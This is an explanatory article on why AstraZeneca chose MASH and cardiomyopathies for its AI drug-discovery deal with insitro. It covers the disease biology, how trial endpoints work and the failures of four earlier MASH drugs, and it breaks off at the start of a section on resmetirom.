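# Why AstraZeneca chose MASH and heart muscle disease for its AI drug discovery deal with insitro

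## The deal, the two diseases and how their drugs are tested

On 15 October 2026 the British drugmaker AstraZeneca announced that it would pay insitro, a Californian biotech company that uses machine learning to study disease, to look for new drug targets. The search covers metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe form of fatty liver disease, and the cardiomyopathies, which are diseases of the heart muscle. A target is the gene or protein on which a drug acts, and choosing one is the first step in developing a drug. If the chosen protein plays no real part in the disease, even an excellent molecule against it can fail in patients, often a decade after the choice was made.

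Wingrove (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro*, that AstraZeneca is paying $40 million upfront. insitro can earn up to about $1.46 billion more in milestone payments, which are due only if a programme passes agreed steps in development or sales, plus a single-digit percentage royalty on sales. The $1.5 billion in the headlines is therefore the most insitro can receive before royalties. The upfront payment is less than 3% of that, and most early research programmes never reach the market. The firm commitment is small for a company with annual sales above $50 billion.

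insitro does the early work with what it calls its Virtual Human platform. The platform combines machine learning and lab-grown cell models with human genetics and functional genomics (experiments that alter genes in cells to see what changes), according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). Data from both companies go into it, according to 金融界's *阿斯利康(AZN.US)加入“AI+制药”热潮* (2026), a Chinese market report. insitro looks for the biology that causes each disease, AstraZeneca nominates the targets that it wants to pursue, and insitro then takes those targets as far as a development candidate, meaning a specific molecule good enough to prepare for human trials. From there AstraZeneca runs and pays for the clinical trials. It also handles registration with regulators and holds exclusive worldwide rights to the products it selects, according to Коммерсантъ's *AstraZeneca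 заключила сделку на $1,5 млрд для разработки лекарств с помощью ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The companies have given no date by which a drug might reach patients.

insitro's chief executive, Daphne Koller, told an interviewer quoted by 金融界 that the company's MASH work was already well advanced and could produce targets fairly soon, while the heart research might take longer. insitro also has its own MASH drug candidate. Its main published work outside the liver has been in neuroscience rather than heart disease.

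### The reasons AstraZeneca has given

AstraZeneca explained its choice, according to Wingrove's report, by saying that both diseases have historically lacked effective treatments because researchers have struggled to pinpoint their root biological drivers. pharmaphorum quotes the company as calling them "complex heterogeneous diseases where there is significant unmet need". "Heterogeneous" here means that patients with the same diagnosis may have developed the disease through different biological pathways, so a drug that blocks one pathway may help only some of them.

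Sharon Barr, who heads biopharmaceuticals research and development at AstraZeneca, spoke mostly about targets in general, telling Reuters that choosing new ones is among the hardest things the company does. Barr said that by the time a target appears in a major journal, competitors can read about it too, and AstraZeneca is already late. A company that spots a target's link to a disease early and tests it in cells gets a head start. Barr added that AI tools used by experienced scientists let the company test fewer molecules in the lab.

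This explains why a drugmaker would pay for target discovery, but much less about why AstraZeneca chose these two diseases. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the nerve disease on which insitro works with Bristol Myers Squibb, is also complex, short of good drugs and poorly understood at its root. The description also fits the two chosen areas unevenly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved resmetirom for MASH in 2024 and semaglutide in 2025, so the word "historically" is important in AstraZeneca's statement. In some cardiomyopathies, scientists already know the single gene at the root of the disease. Anyone who wants a fuller answer has to infer it from the drugs that companies, including AstraZeneca, have already tried.

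### How fat in the liver becomes MASH and then cirrhosis

MASH is the progressive form of a much more common condition, metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD). Until 2023 doctors called MASH non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, or NASH, and most older trials use that name.

The disease begins when fat builds up in the liver. A healthy liver takes up fatty acids from the blood, burns some and exports the rest. In people with insulin resistance, whose tissues respond weakly to the hormone insulin, fat tissue releases too many fatty acids and the liver makes more fat from sugar, a process called de novo lipogenesis. The surplus collects as droplets inside the liver cells. Doctors call this steatosis when at least 5% of liver cells contain visible fat. They diagnose MASLD when a person with steatosis also has a metabolic risk factor, such as obesity, type 2 diabetes or high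 blood pressure, and no other cause explains the fat. Many people never progress beyond this stage.

In some of them, certain fats and their by-products damage liver cells, which swell and lose their normal shape. Pathologists call this ballooning. Injured and dying cells attract immune cells, which cause inflammation and further injury. Once fat, inflammation and ballooning appear together, the patient has MASH.

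Scarring, or fibrosis, results from the liver's repair of the damage. Chemical signals from injured tissue activate the liver's stellate cells, which normally store vitamin A, and these cells start to deposit collagen. Pathologists grade the scarring from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). At F1 the scars are confined to small areas, at F2 they have spread further, and at F3 bands of scar tissue connect different parts of the liver's structure. At F4 scar tissue has divided the liver into nodules, and blood no longer flows through it freely.

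A person with cirrhosis can feel well for years, because the remaining liver cells still do enough work. Then pressure builds in the vein that feeds the liver. Fluid collects in the abdomen, and veins in the gullet may bleed. Toxins that the liver no longer clears can cause confusion. Doctors call this stage decompensation, and many patients who reach it will die without a transplant. Cirrhosis also raises the risk of liver cancer.

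The disease usually progresses over decades, but it can stop or reverse, particularly with weight loss. Fibrosis, or scarring, is one of the strongest predictors of a bad outcome, as insitro (2026) noted when it presented animal data on its own MASH candidate. Drug developers therefore pay close attention to scarring, and clearing fat from the liver is not enough to show that a drug provides the benefit patients most need.

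### How many people have it, and what they die of

About 100 million people in the United States have MASLD, and most have no symptoms and go undiagnosed for years, according to a 2024 announcement by insitro. That is close to a third of the population, similar to the global rate. In a 2023 review in the journal *Hepatology*, Younossi and colleagues estimated that about 30% of adults worldwide have fatty liver disease and about 5% have MASH. A MASH drug would treat an even smaller group. When the FDA approved resmetirom, it cited an estimate that 6 to 8 million Americans have MASH with moderate to advanced scarring. Company presentations tend to lead with the largest figure, the 100 million with MASLD, though most of those people will never need a liver drug.

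Deaths are harder to count, since a death certificate may list only cirrhosis or liver cancer and leave out the disease that led to it. The same 2023 review pooled studies that followed people with fatty liver disease and found that, each year, about four in every 1,000 died of heart disease and about one in every 1,000 died of liver disease.

Those proportions largely explain why drug companies group a liver disease with heart and metabolic diseases. Obesity, type 2 diabetes and abnormal blood fats drive both MASLD and fatty build-up in the arteries, so the same patients tend to have both. A fatty liver also makes the build-up worse by releasing more fat-carrying particles into the blood. AstraZeneca runs its heart, kidney and metabolic research as a single unit, and its press release on the insitro deal, to which Коммерсантъ links, describes the two areas together as "difficult-to-treat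 cardiometabolic diseases".

The label fits MASH better than the cardiomyopathies. The heart disease that kills people with fatty livers is mostly disease of the arteries. Cardiomyopathies are disorders of the heart muscle itself. Many are inherited, and a thin person with healthy arteries and a healthy liver can have one. Shared patients are therefore a good reason for a company to work on MASH alongside heart disease in general, but a weak reason to pair it with heart muscle disease.

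### The cardiomyopathies

In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the heart wall grows abnormally thick, most often because of an inherited fault in a gene for one of the proteins that make muscle contract. The thick muscle relaxes poorly, and in many patients it partly blocks blood flow out of the heart. The disease can also cause sudden death in young athletes.

In dilated cardiomyopathy, the heart's main pumping chamber stretches, its wall weakens and each beat moves less blood. Causes include faults in dozens of genes, viral infection, heavy drinking and some cancer drugs, but in many patients doctors find no cause. The disease is a leading reason for heart transplants.

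Transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM) starts with transthyretin, a protein made by the liver that carries a thyroid hormone and vitamin A through the blood. The protein circulates in units of four linked copies. When a unit falls apart, its pieces can misfold, clump into fibres and build up in the heart, which slowly stiffens. Some patients inherit an unstable form of the protein, while in others the normal form misfolds with age.

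AstraZeneca's phrase "root biological drivers" means something different in each of these diseases. In ATTR-CM, researchers know which protein causes the disease, and existing drugs keep it from misfolding or lower its production. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, they know many of the faulty genes, and a drug that calms the overactive muscle is on the market. Dilated cardiomyopathy comes closest to the problem AstraZeneca described. But in their public accounts of the deal, Wingrove and pharmaphorum refer only to "cardiomyopathies" as a group, so the deal shouldn't be read as a bet on any one of them.

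### Finding a target in human genes

insitro's approach leans on a method called the genome-wide association study. Researchers take a large number of people, often hundreds of thousands, measure some trait in each of them, and check millions of points in the genome for variants that are more common in people who have more of the trait. With so many comparisons, some variants will seem to matter by luck, so researchers accept only those that pass a very strict statistical threshold.

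A variant that passes marks a stretch of DNA, but further experiments are needed to find out which gene in that stretch affects the disease, and how. The variant's effect on any one person is usually tiny. The result is valuable because people receive their variants at conception, before any illness, so the disease cannot have caused the variant. If people born with a less active version of a gene get less liver disease, a drug that turns the gene down might have the same effect. Drug developers call this human genetic evidence. However, a gene that affects whether a disease starts may have little effect in a patient who has had the disease for twenty years, and taking a drug in middle age is different from having a variant since birth.

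MASH is especially difficult to study with this method because its most important trait, scarring (fibrosis), is normally measured by needle biopsy of the liver, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of volunteers. insitro says this is a main reason good MASH targets have been hard to find. It instead uses machine learning to estimate liver fat and fibrosis from scans and other data already in large health databases.

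Once researchers have a gene, they need a way to act on it. Many conventional drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein, but plenty of proteins have no suitable pocket. RNA silencing avoids this problem by acting before the protein is made. A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into messenger RNA and then reading the copy. A short strand of synthetic genetic material, either a small interfering RNA (siRNA) or an antisense oligonucleotide, can pair with the messenger RNA and cause the cell to destroy it, so the cell makes less of the protein.

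The liver is the easiest organ to reach in this way. Chemists attach the strand to a sugar called GalNAc, which binds to a protein on the surface of liver cells and carries the strand inside. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly delivers for AI-powered insitro to clear siRNA molecules’ path* lists four approved medicines that Alnylam, a company specialising in RNA drugs, delivers this way: Givlaari, Oxlumo, Amvuttra and Leqvio. Amvuttra lowers transthyretin, the protein behind ATTR-CM, so it treats a heart disease by acting in the liver. Heart muscle has no equally simple delivery route, so a good genetic target there is harder to turn into a drug.

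### How companies test MASH drugs

New drugs pass through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for a first sign of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with placebo or standard treatment in a larger group, and regulators base their decisions mainly on the results of those trials.

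MASH progresses slowly, so a phase 3 trial that waited for patients to develop liver failure would need thousands of people and many years. Developers instead compare liver biopsies taken before treatment and after a year or more. For each biopsy, a doctor removes a thin core of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist scores four features under a microscope.

| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Score |
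|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Share of liver cells that contain fat | 0 to 3 |
| Inflammation | Clusters of immune cells | 0 to 3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, injured liver cells | 0 to 2 |
| Fibrosis | Extent of scarring | F0 to F4 |

The activity score is the sum of the scores for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning, and ranges from 0 to 8. Fibrosis, or scarring, is scored separately. A typical phase 3 trial admits patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis at stage F2 or F3, who are sick enough to need treatment but do not yet have cirrhosis.

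In draft guidance from December 2018, the FDA set out two ways for a MASH drug to succeed. The first is MASH resolution, in which the pathologist no longer sees steatohepatitis on the second biopsy and scarring has not worsened. The biopsy must score 0 for ballooning and 0 or 1 for inflammation, but fat may remain. The second is fibrosis improvement, in which scarring falls by at least one stage and the steatohepatitis does not worsen.

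A patient can meet one endpoint and miss the other. For example, a patient might enter a trial with scores of 3 for steatosis, 2 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning, and with F3 scarring. If the second biopsy shows scores of 1, 1 and 0 with scarring still at F3, the patient counts as a success on resolution and a failure on fibrosis. If the scores are unchanged but scarring has improved to F2, the patient counts as a success on fibrosis and a failure on resolution. The FDA has accepted success on either endpoint, while the European Medicines Agency has asked companies to show both, so the same data can be enough for the FDA but not for the European agency.

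Trial reports usually give the share of patients who met an endpoint on the drug and the share who met it on placebo. The placebo-adjusted difference is the first minus the second. If 30% respond on the drug and 14% on placebo, the difference is 16 percentage points, or roughly one extra responder for every six people treated. This adjustment matters a lot in MASH because a fair number of placebo patients appear to improve. Some do improve, since people who join trials often lose weight. Others only appear to, because a biopsy samples about one fifty-thousandth of the liver and the second biopsy may hit a less scarred spot. Pathologists also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same slide. All this variation makes a modest drug effect harder to detect and small differences between separate trials close to meaningless.

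### Approval on a biopsy, and the search for a replacement

A better biopsy result is only a stand-in, or surrogate endpoint, for what patients want, which is to avoid liver failure and live longer. Under US law, the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease with few treatments, based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict real benefit. The company must then confirm that benefit, which costs more than winning the initial approval. In MASH, companies usually do this by continuing the same trial for several more years and counting cases of cirrhosis, decompensation, liver transplant and death. If the benefit isn't confirmed, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

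Doctors have several ways to assess a liver without a biopsy. A form of magnetic resonance imaging measures fat, and blood tests give a rough estimate of scarring. Transient elastography, better known by the brand name FibroScan, sends a small vibration through the liver and measures its speed, which is higher in stiff tissue such as scars. Companies use these tests to choose patients for trials and to get early readings in phase 2. Each test has limits. For example, inflammation can also stiffen a liver, so a FibroScan reading may fall after treatment because inflammation has eased, even though the scars remain.

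In August 2025 the FDA accepted a proposal to consider liver stiffness, measured by elastography, as a surrogate endpoint for trials in patients with moderate to advanced scarring. Acceptance opens a formal review but does not by itself allow companies to drop the biopsy. In December the agency endorsed a different tool, AIM-NASH, software that scores digital images of biopsy slides for a pathologist to check. The European regulator had endorsed the same software in March. AIM-NASH should reduce disagreement between pathologists, but patients still need a biopsy. If regulators eventually accept stiffness or a blood test in place of biopsy, MASH trials would become cheaper and easier to fill. That would help any company that starts looking for targets now, because it will not reach phase 3 for years.

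### How heart trials count success

Heart muscle disease trials also use stand-in measures, such as how far a patient can walk in six minutes or the blood level of NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that a strained heart releases. ATTR-CM progresses faster than MASH and kills a larger share of patients, so large trials can count deaths and hospital stays directly.

They usually do so with a composite endpoint, which combines several kinds of event, such as death from heart disease and urgent hospital visits for heart failure, into one measure. This gives the trial more events to count, so it can reach an answer sooner and with fewer patients. The result is less clear, though, because the combined figure can look good even if the drug prevents only hospital visits and has no effect on deaths. Careful readers therefore check each part separately.

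Researchers normally report the comparison as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the drug group divided by the rate in the placebo group. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.75 means the event rate was 25% lower on the drug. The ratio comes with a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the ratio is 0.75 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.94, the drug very probably works. If the interval is instead 0.55 to 1.02, it includes 1, so by the usual convention the trial has failed, even though its best estimate is still a 25% reduction.

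## Obeticholic acid, selonsertib, elafibranor and cenicriviroc: MASH drugs that failed late

Between 2019 and 2023, four once-promising MASH drugs failed in phase 3 trials or did not win FDA approval: Intercept's obeticholic acid, Gilead's selonsertib, Genfit's elafibranor and cenicriviroc, from Allergan, which later became part of AbbVie. The main analyses of their phase 3 trials covered about 5,000 patients. These failures are the best-known evidence for AstraZeneca's statement that researchers have struggled to find what drives the disease, but the drugs did not all fail for the same reason.

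The table shows the main result for the highest dose in each trial. The patient numbers cover everyone in the analysis, including people on lower doses.

| Drug | Target | Phase 3 trial | Patients | Endpoint | Drug | Placebo | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeticholic acid | FXR | REGENERATE | 931 | Fibrosis improvement at 18 months | 22.4% | 9.6% | +12.8 |
| Selonsertib | ASK1 | STELLAR-3 (F3) | 802 | Fibrosis improvement at 48 weeks | 9.6% | 13.2% | −3.6 |
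| Selonsertib | ASK1 | STELLAR-4 (F4) | 877 | Fibrosis improvement at 48 weeks | 14.4% | 12.8% | +1.6 |
| Elafibranor | PPAR-alpha and PPAR-delta | RESOLVE-IT | 1,070 | MASH resolution at 72 weeks | 19.2% | 14.7% | +4.5 |
| Cenicriviroc | CCR2 and CCR5 | AURORA | 1,293 | Fibrosis improvement at 12 months | 22.3% | 25.5% | −3.2 |

### Obeticholic acid

Obeticholic acid is a modified bile acid. Bile acids help the gut absorb fat, and they also act as signals by binding to the farnesoid X receptor (FXR), a protein in liver and gut cells that switches genes on and off. When FXR is active, the liver turns less cholesterol into bile acids. *Lessons on Drug Development*, a review of fatty liver trials, reports that active FXR also reduces liver fat and scarring in animals. The review describes obeticholic acid as about 100 times as potent as its natural counterpart.

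The phase 2 evidence for obeticholic acid was good. In the FLINT trial, patients took 25 mg of the drug or a placebo for 72 weeks. The review *Drug discovery and treatment paradigms in nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* reports that the disease activity score fell by at least two points, without worse scarring, in 45% of patients on the drug and 21% on placebo. Scarring improved in 35% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo. There was already a warning about blood fats, however. In a six-week study of 64 people with diabetes, published in 2013, the drug made patients more sensitive to insulin but worsened their cholesterol profile, according to *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists*.

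Intercept then enrolled about 2,500 people in REGENERATE. It planned to seek accelerated approval if the first 931 patients, who had F2 or F3 scarring, did well enough on either biopsy endpoint at 18 months, then continue the trial to confirm the benefit. In the first analysis, in 2019, scarring improved in 23% of patients on 25 mg and 12% on placebo, figures the consumer group Public Citizen later cited in its *Testimony Regarding Obeticholic Acid* (2023). The 10 mg dose missed the trial's threshold for success, and neither dose clearly beat placebo on MASH resolution.

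This was still the first phase 3 trial to show that a drug could reduce scarring in MASH. But the FDA refused to approve the drug in June 2020. Intercept said the agency considered the benefit predicted from the biopsies too uncertain to outweigh the risks.

Intercept responded by having a panel of pathologists reread the same patients' biopsies and using the scores on which they agreed. The result held up, with 22.4% of patients improving on the drug and 9.6% on placebo, according to HCPLive's *Positive Topline Results for New NASH Drug*. In *Results from a new efficacy and safety analysis of the REGENERATE trial*, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) also found signs of benefit in patients whose fibrosis stage had not changed, and concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA accepted a new application in January 2023 and put it to a committee of outside experts that May.

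By then the argument was mostly about side effects. Frank Anania, who was acting head of the FDA's liver division, estimated for the committee that treating 1,000 patients for one year would lead to 263 additional patients with itching, 198 with abnormal blood fats, 12 with gallbladder disease, 11 with mild liver injury caused by the drug and two or three with moderate liver injury (Healio, *‘Unfavorable benefit-risk’*, 2023). These numbers would roughly double over two years.

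On the second reading of the biopsies, treating 1,000 patients for 18 months would reduce scarring by at least one stage in about 128 who would not have improved on placebo. So for each patient whose scarring improved because of the drug, about two developed itching within the first year. Reducing scarring matters more than avoiding itching, since it could one day spare a patient a transplant. But people with F2 or F3 scarring usually feel well, and many never reach cirrhosis. They are also more likely to die of heart disease than of liver disease, so a drug that raises LDL cholesterol is an awkward choice for them.

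FDA staff also worried that the drug might cause patients to develop diabetes sooner. Because treatment would be lifelong, doctors would have to manage all of these problems for decades. In a briefing quoted in BioSpace's *Intercept’s NASH Treatment Fails to Win Support of FDA Advisory Committee*, the staff described "multiple risk mitigation strategies with low likelihood of effectiveness". Supporters of approval could reply that no MASH drug was on the market, that statins lower LDL cholesterol, and that patients who itched could stop taking the pills.

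The committee agreed with the staff, voting 12 to 2, with two abstentions, that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and 15 to 1 against accelerated approval, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2023). The FDA rejected the drug again in June 2023. Intercept ended its MASH work, cut about a third of its staff and was sold to the Italian company Alfasigma later that year.

In the final REGENERATE results, presented in 2024, fewer patients on 25 mg of obeticholic acid had progressed to cirrhosis on biopsy, but HCPLive (2024) reported only a trend in the drug's favour for clinical outcomes. Intercept stopped work on MASH before the trial could show whether improvement on biopsy led to fewer liver failures and deaths.

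Obeticholic acid also lost the use it was already approved for. Intercept had sold it since 2016 as Ocaliva for primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the bile ducts. In 2024 FDA staff questioned the follow-up data for that disease too, as BioSpace's *Intercept’s Ocaliva in Jeopardy as FDA Questions Efficacy, Safety Ahead of Adcomm* reported. Intercept withdrew the drug from the US market in September 2025 at the FDA's request.

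### Selonsertib and cenicriviroc

Gilead and Allergan bet that a drug could stop inflammation and scarring directly, even if the liver stayed full of fat.

Selonsertib blocks the enzyme apoptosis signal-regulating kinase 1 (ASK1). Stress inside a liver cell activates ASK1, which activates other enzymes, including p38, that promote cell death, inflammation and scarring. The animal evidence was strong. Mice bred without the gene for ASK1 kept healthy livers on a high-fat diet, and in another strain, bred to develop liver inflammation and scarring, selonsertib cut a chemical marker of collagen by about a third, according to the review *ASK1 inhibition*. A 2018 review, *Emerging Therapeutic Targets and Experimental Drugs for the Treatment of NAFLD*, reported that blocking ASK1 had helped both mice and monkeys.

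The human evidence was much weaker. Gilead's phase 2 trial had 72 patients, lasted 24 weeks and had no placebo group. Patients knew which treatment they were taking, and the comparison group took simtuzumab, a Gilead antibody that has since proved ineffective. *Diagnostic and therapeutic strategies for non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* reports that scarring improved in 13 of 30 patients (43%) in the 18 mg selonsertib group and in 2 of 10 (20%) on simtuzumab alone. Because the comparison group was so small, the confidence interval around its 20% ran from 3% to 56%.

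Gilead went straight on to two phase 3 trials, STELLAR-3 in patients with F3 scarring and STELLAR-4 in patients with compensated cirrhosis. Both failed in 2019. *Selonsertib for patients with bridging fibrosis or compensated cirrhosis due to NASH* (Harrison, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reported no effect on scarring at either dose, and no benefit in blood tests, progression to cirrhosis or liver-related events. The drug blocked its target, ASK1, without visibly changing the disease. Liver tissue from treated patients contained less activated p38, and the reduction was larger at the higher dose.

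Cenicriviroc blocks CCR2 and CCR5, two receptors on the surface of immune cells. An injured liver releases chemokines, small proteins that attract immune cells from the blood, and the cells detect them through receptors like these. CCR2 and CCR5 also help to activate the liver's scar-forming stellate cells, so researchers hoped that one pill would reduce both inflammation and scarring, as *An Update on the Chemokine System in the Development of NAFLD* explains.

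In *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of cenicriviroc for treatment of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Friedman, Seyedkazemi and colleagues (2018) reported the results of the phase 2 CENTAUR trial, which compared cenicriviroc with placebo in 289 patients. The trial missed its main goal, a lower activity score after a year. Scarring, a secondary endpoint, improved in 20% of patients on the drug and 10% of those on placebo. According to the magazine Hep, the researchers called this finding "potentially paradigm-shifting" because it challenged the common assumption that a MASH drug has to correct the underlying metabolic disease.

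Allergan started the phase 3 trial, AURORA, based on CENTAUR's first-year results, but the second-year results were less encouraging. The review *Advances and Emerging Therapies in the Treatment of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis* reports that scarring improved in 24% of patients who switched from placebo to cenicriviroc and 17% of those who stayed on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

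AURORA enrolled 1,778 patients with F2 or F3 scarring before Allergan's new owner, AbbVie, stopped it. In *Cenicriviroc Lacked Efficacy to Treat Liver Fibrosis in Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis*, Anstee, Neuschwander-Tetri and colleagues (2023) found that cenicriviroc was safe, but patients on it did slightly worse than those on placebo on both improvement in scarring and resolution of MASH, though chance could explain the difference. The confidence interval allows for a benefit on scarring of at most about two percentage points.

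### Elafibranor and lanifibranor

Elafibranor acts on an earlier step in the disease, how the body handles fat. It activates two of the three PPARs (peroxisome proliferator-activated receptors), which switch on genes for storing and burning fat. PPAR-alpha makes the liver burn more fatty acids, and PPAR-delta has a similar effect in muscle and also calms some immune cells. Elafibranor doesn't act on the third, PPAR-gamma, which moves fat from the liver into fat tissue and makes the body more sensitive to insulin.

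The phase 2 trial of elafibranor, GOLDEN-505, followed 274 patients for a year and missed its main endpoint. Its definition of success was loose enough that patients with mild disease often met it on placebo. When the researchers reanalyzed the results using a stricter definition, close to the one the FDA now uses for MASH resolution, 19% of patients on the higher dose met it, compared with 12% on placebo. Among sicker patients, the figures were 19% and 9%. Genfit used the stricter definition in its phase 3 trial, RESOLVE-IT, and enrolled sicker patients.

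Elafibranor failed in phase 3. In May 2020 Genfit announced that MASH had resolved in 19.2% of patients on the drug, almost exactly the phase 2 figure, but also in 14.7% of those on placebo. Scarring improved in 24.5% of patients on elafibranor and 22.4% on placebo. A rough calculation from Genfit's numbers suggests that the drug's true effect on MASH resolution could be anywhere from zero to about nine percentage points. Unlike AURORA, the trial therefore did not show that the drug has no effect. Genfit stopped the trial and turned to primary biliary cholangitis, for which the FDA approved elafibranor in 2024.

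Lanifibranor, a related drug from the French company Inventiva, may soon show whether the PPARs are good targets for MASH. It activates all three, including PPAR-gamma, which elafibranor does not. Pioglitazone, an old diabetes drug that acts on PPAR-gamma, has improved steatohepatitis in several small trials, though it also makes patients gain weight. In Inventiva's 24-week phase 2 trial, lanifibranor beat placebo on a combined endpoint that required both MASH resolution and fibrosis improvement in the same patient. The company says no drug had done that before, according to the investor news site MarketBeat. Another MarketBeat report, on a company presentation, gives the placebo-adjusted difference as 24 percentage points on the combined endpoint and 18 points on fibrosis alone.

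Those differences are larger than any in the table above, but they come from a short trial that included patients with milder scarring. The phase 3 trial, NATiV3, limits its main group to patients with F2 or F3 scarring and treats them for 72 weeks. Inventiva (2025) announced that the trial finished enrolling in spring 2025, with 1,009 patients in the main group and 410 in an exploratory group. Inventiva (2026) reported that the last patient had completed the final visit by early September 2026. On 23 November, Inventiva (2026) still expected the main results before the end of the year.

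NATiV3 uses the combined endpoint as its main test of success. This endpoint is harder for the drug to meet, but it should reduce the number of placebo patients who appear to improve by chance. If a fifth of placebo patients met each half of the endpoint, and the two halves were unrelated, 4% would meet both. In practice the halves are related, so the real figure would be higher.

### Why the trials failed

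The simplest explanation for these late failures is that three of the four drugs should not have entered phase 3 on the evidence available. Cenicriviroc and elafibranor had both missed their main phase 2 endpoint, and their developers went ahead on the basis of a secondary result or a new definition of the endpoint. The more endpoints a trial has, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by chance. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of five unrelated endpoints passes the usual 5% test is about 23%. Selonsertib's phase 2 trial had no placebo group. Obeticholic acid was the exception, since it met its main goal in FLINT and then reduced scarring again in REGENERATE. No effective drug for MASH was on the market, so the potential reward for being first was large, which probably made companies more willing to take risks.

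Weak early evidence explains why the companies were surprised, but not why the drugs failed. *An Update on the Chemokine System* attributes cenicriviroc's failure to the complexity of the disease, which involves many immune and metabolic pathways. Blocking a protein that is active in a diseased liver can have little effect, because other pathways make up for its loss. People usually mean this when they say that a drug acted too far downstream. Liver cells keep releasing distress signals as long as surplus fat injures them, and selonsertib or cenicriviroc could interrupt only some of those signals.

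The two drugs that the FDA later approved for MASH, resmetirom and semaglutide, both act on metabolism, which supports this view. Acting early in the disease process seems to help, but it isn't enough, because elafibranor also acts on metabolism and it failed.

Treatment may also have started too late. Mice without ASK1 never developed the disease, whereas patients in the STELLAR trials already had advanced scarring when treatment began. The enzyme may help to start the damage but do little to maintain it decades later. The STELLAR results cannot distinguish this from the simpler explanation that ASK1 never mattered much in people.

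Other explanations concern the trials themselves. Biopsy readings vary so much that every trial misclassifies some patients. Suppose a drug truly reduces scarring in 25% of patients and placebo does in 10%, a gap of 15 points. If the biopsies misclassify one patient in five, in either direction, the trial will record improvement in 35% of patients on the drug and 26% on placebo. The gap shrinks to 9 points, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect the drug's effect. The error also raises the placebo response to roughly the level seen in AURORA.

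When the panel reread the REGENERATE biopsies, the response on the drug hardly changed, but the placebo response fell from 12% to 9.6%. Better reading therefore widened the gap between drug and placebo from about 11 points to about 13, a useful gain but too small to turn a failed drug into a good one. Inventiva has studied another source of variation, and at a liver conference in November 2025 it presented a comparison of biopsy readings from digital images and glass slides (Inventiva, 2025).

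The placebo response varied widely between the trials. Scarring improved in 9.6% of placebo patients in REGENERATE, about 13% in the two STELLAR trials, 22.4% in RESOLVE-IT and 25.5% in AURORA. That spread of about 16 points is larger than the effect of any of the four drugs, and it partly reflects differences between the patients and in how the pathologists worked. A high placebo response may well have hidden a small benefit from elafibranor. It can't explain selonsertib's failure, because selonsertib's trials had a fairly low placebo response and found no benefit on several other measures. It doesn't strengthen the case for cenicriviroc much either, because even if errors had hidden almost half of the largest effect consistent with AURORA's results, the real benefit would be only about three points.

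The remaining explanation is that MASH is several diseases under one name. All four companies chose patients by how their livers looked under a microscope, without sorting them by what had caused the damage. If a drug raised the response rate by 15 percentage points in a third of patients and did nothing for the rest, the overall difference would be 5 points, close to what Genfit saw. This explanation is closest to AstraZeneca's description of MASH as a heterogeneous disease. It is attractive partly because it is hard to disprove, since almost any failed drug might have worked in some group that nobody identified. No one has yet shown which patients, if any, would have benefited from these drugs.

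### How well AstraZeneca's explanation fits

Selonsertib best fits AstraZeneca's claim that researchers had not pinpointed the drivers of MASH. Gilead's drug blocked a plausible target enzyme in human livers, but the patients' disease continued as before. Cenicriviroc fits the claim nearly as well. The case for both drugs' targets came mainly from mice, which develop fatty livers within months from special diets or altered genes, while people develop MASH over decades. A company might hope to avoid this sort of mistake by starting from human genetics.

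Elafibranor is harder to classify. Researchers have long known that how the body stores and burns fat is central to MASH, so Genfit had a basis for targeting it. Its drug may have been too weak, or it may have needed the PPAR-gamma activity that lanifibranor adds. If lanifibranor succeeds in the NATiV3 trial, elafibranor will look more like a poor choice within a good family of targets, whereas a failure would make the case against the whole family much stronger.

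Obeticholic acid is a poor example of a drug that failed because MASH was not well understood. It activates FXR, a well-understood receptor, and it reduced scarring in two separate trials. It failed because its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The drug made patients itch, and knowing more about the causes of MASH would not have reduced the itching.

FDA staff described the side effects as off-target, but *Drug discovery and treatment paradigms* treats the rise in LDL cholesterol as an effect of FXR drugs in general. That makes sense, because a liver that turns less cholesterol into bile acids has more cholesterol left over. At least some of the harm may have come from the target itself. A company choosing a target therefore needs to know what it does in the rest of the body as well as in the diseased liver. Human genetics can help, since people born with a more or less active version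 of a gene live with all of its effects. But genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a drug will succeed. AstraZeneca's AZD2693 was aimed at one of the best-established genetic causes of MASH, and it also failed.

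## Resmetirom: the first approved MASH drug

Resmetirom is a once-daily pill that the American company Madrigal Pharmaceuticals sells as Rezdiffra. In March 2024 it became the first drug the FDA approved for MASH, nine months after the agency rejected obeticholic acid for the second time. The two drugs reduced scarring by about the same amount in their main trials. Resmetirom also cleared steatohepatitis in many more patients than placebo did, and its side effects are easier to tolerate than those of obeticholic acid. But about three in four patients on resmetirom had no improvement in scarring after a year.

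### How resmetirom works

The thyroid gland mostly releases thyroxine, a fairly inactive hormone, which the liver and other tissues convert into a more active form. The active hormone binds to thyroid hormone receptors, proteins in the cell nucleus that switch genes on and off. In the liver, this makes cells burn more fatty acids and remove more LDL cholesterol from the blood.

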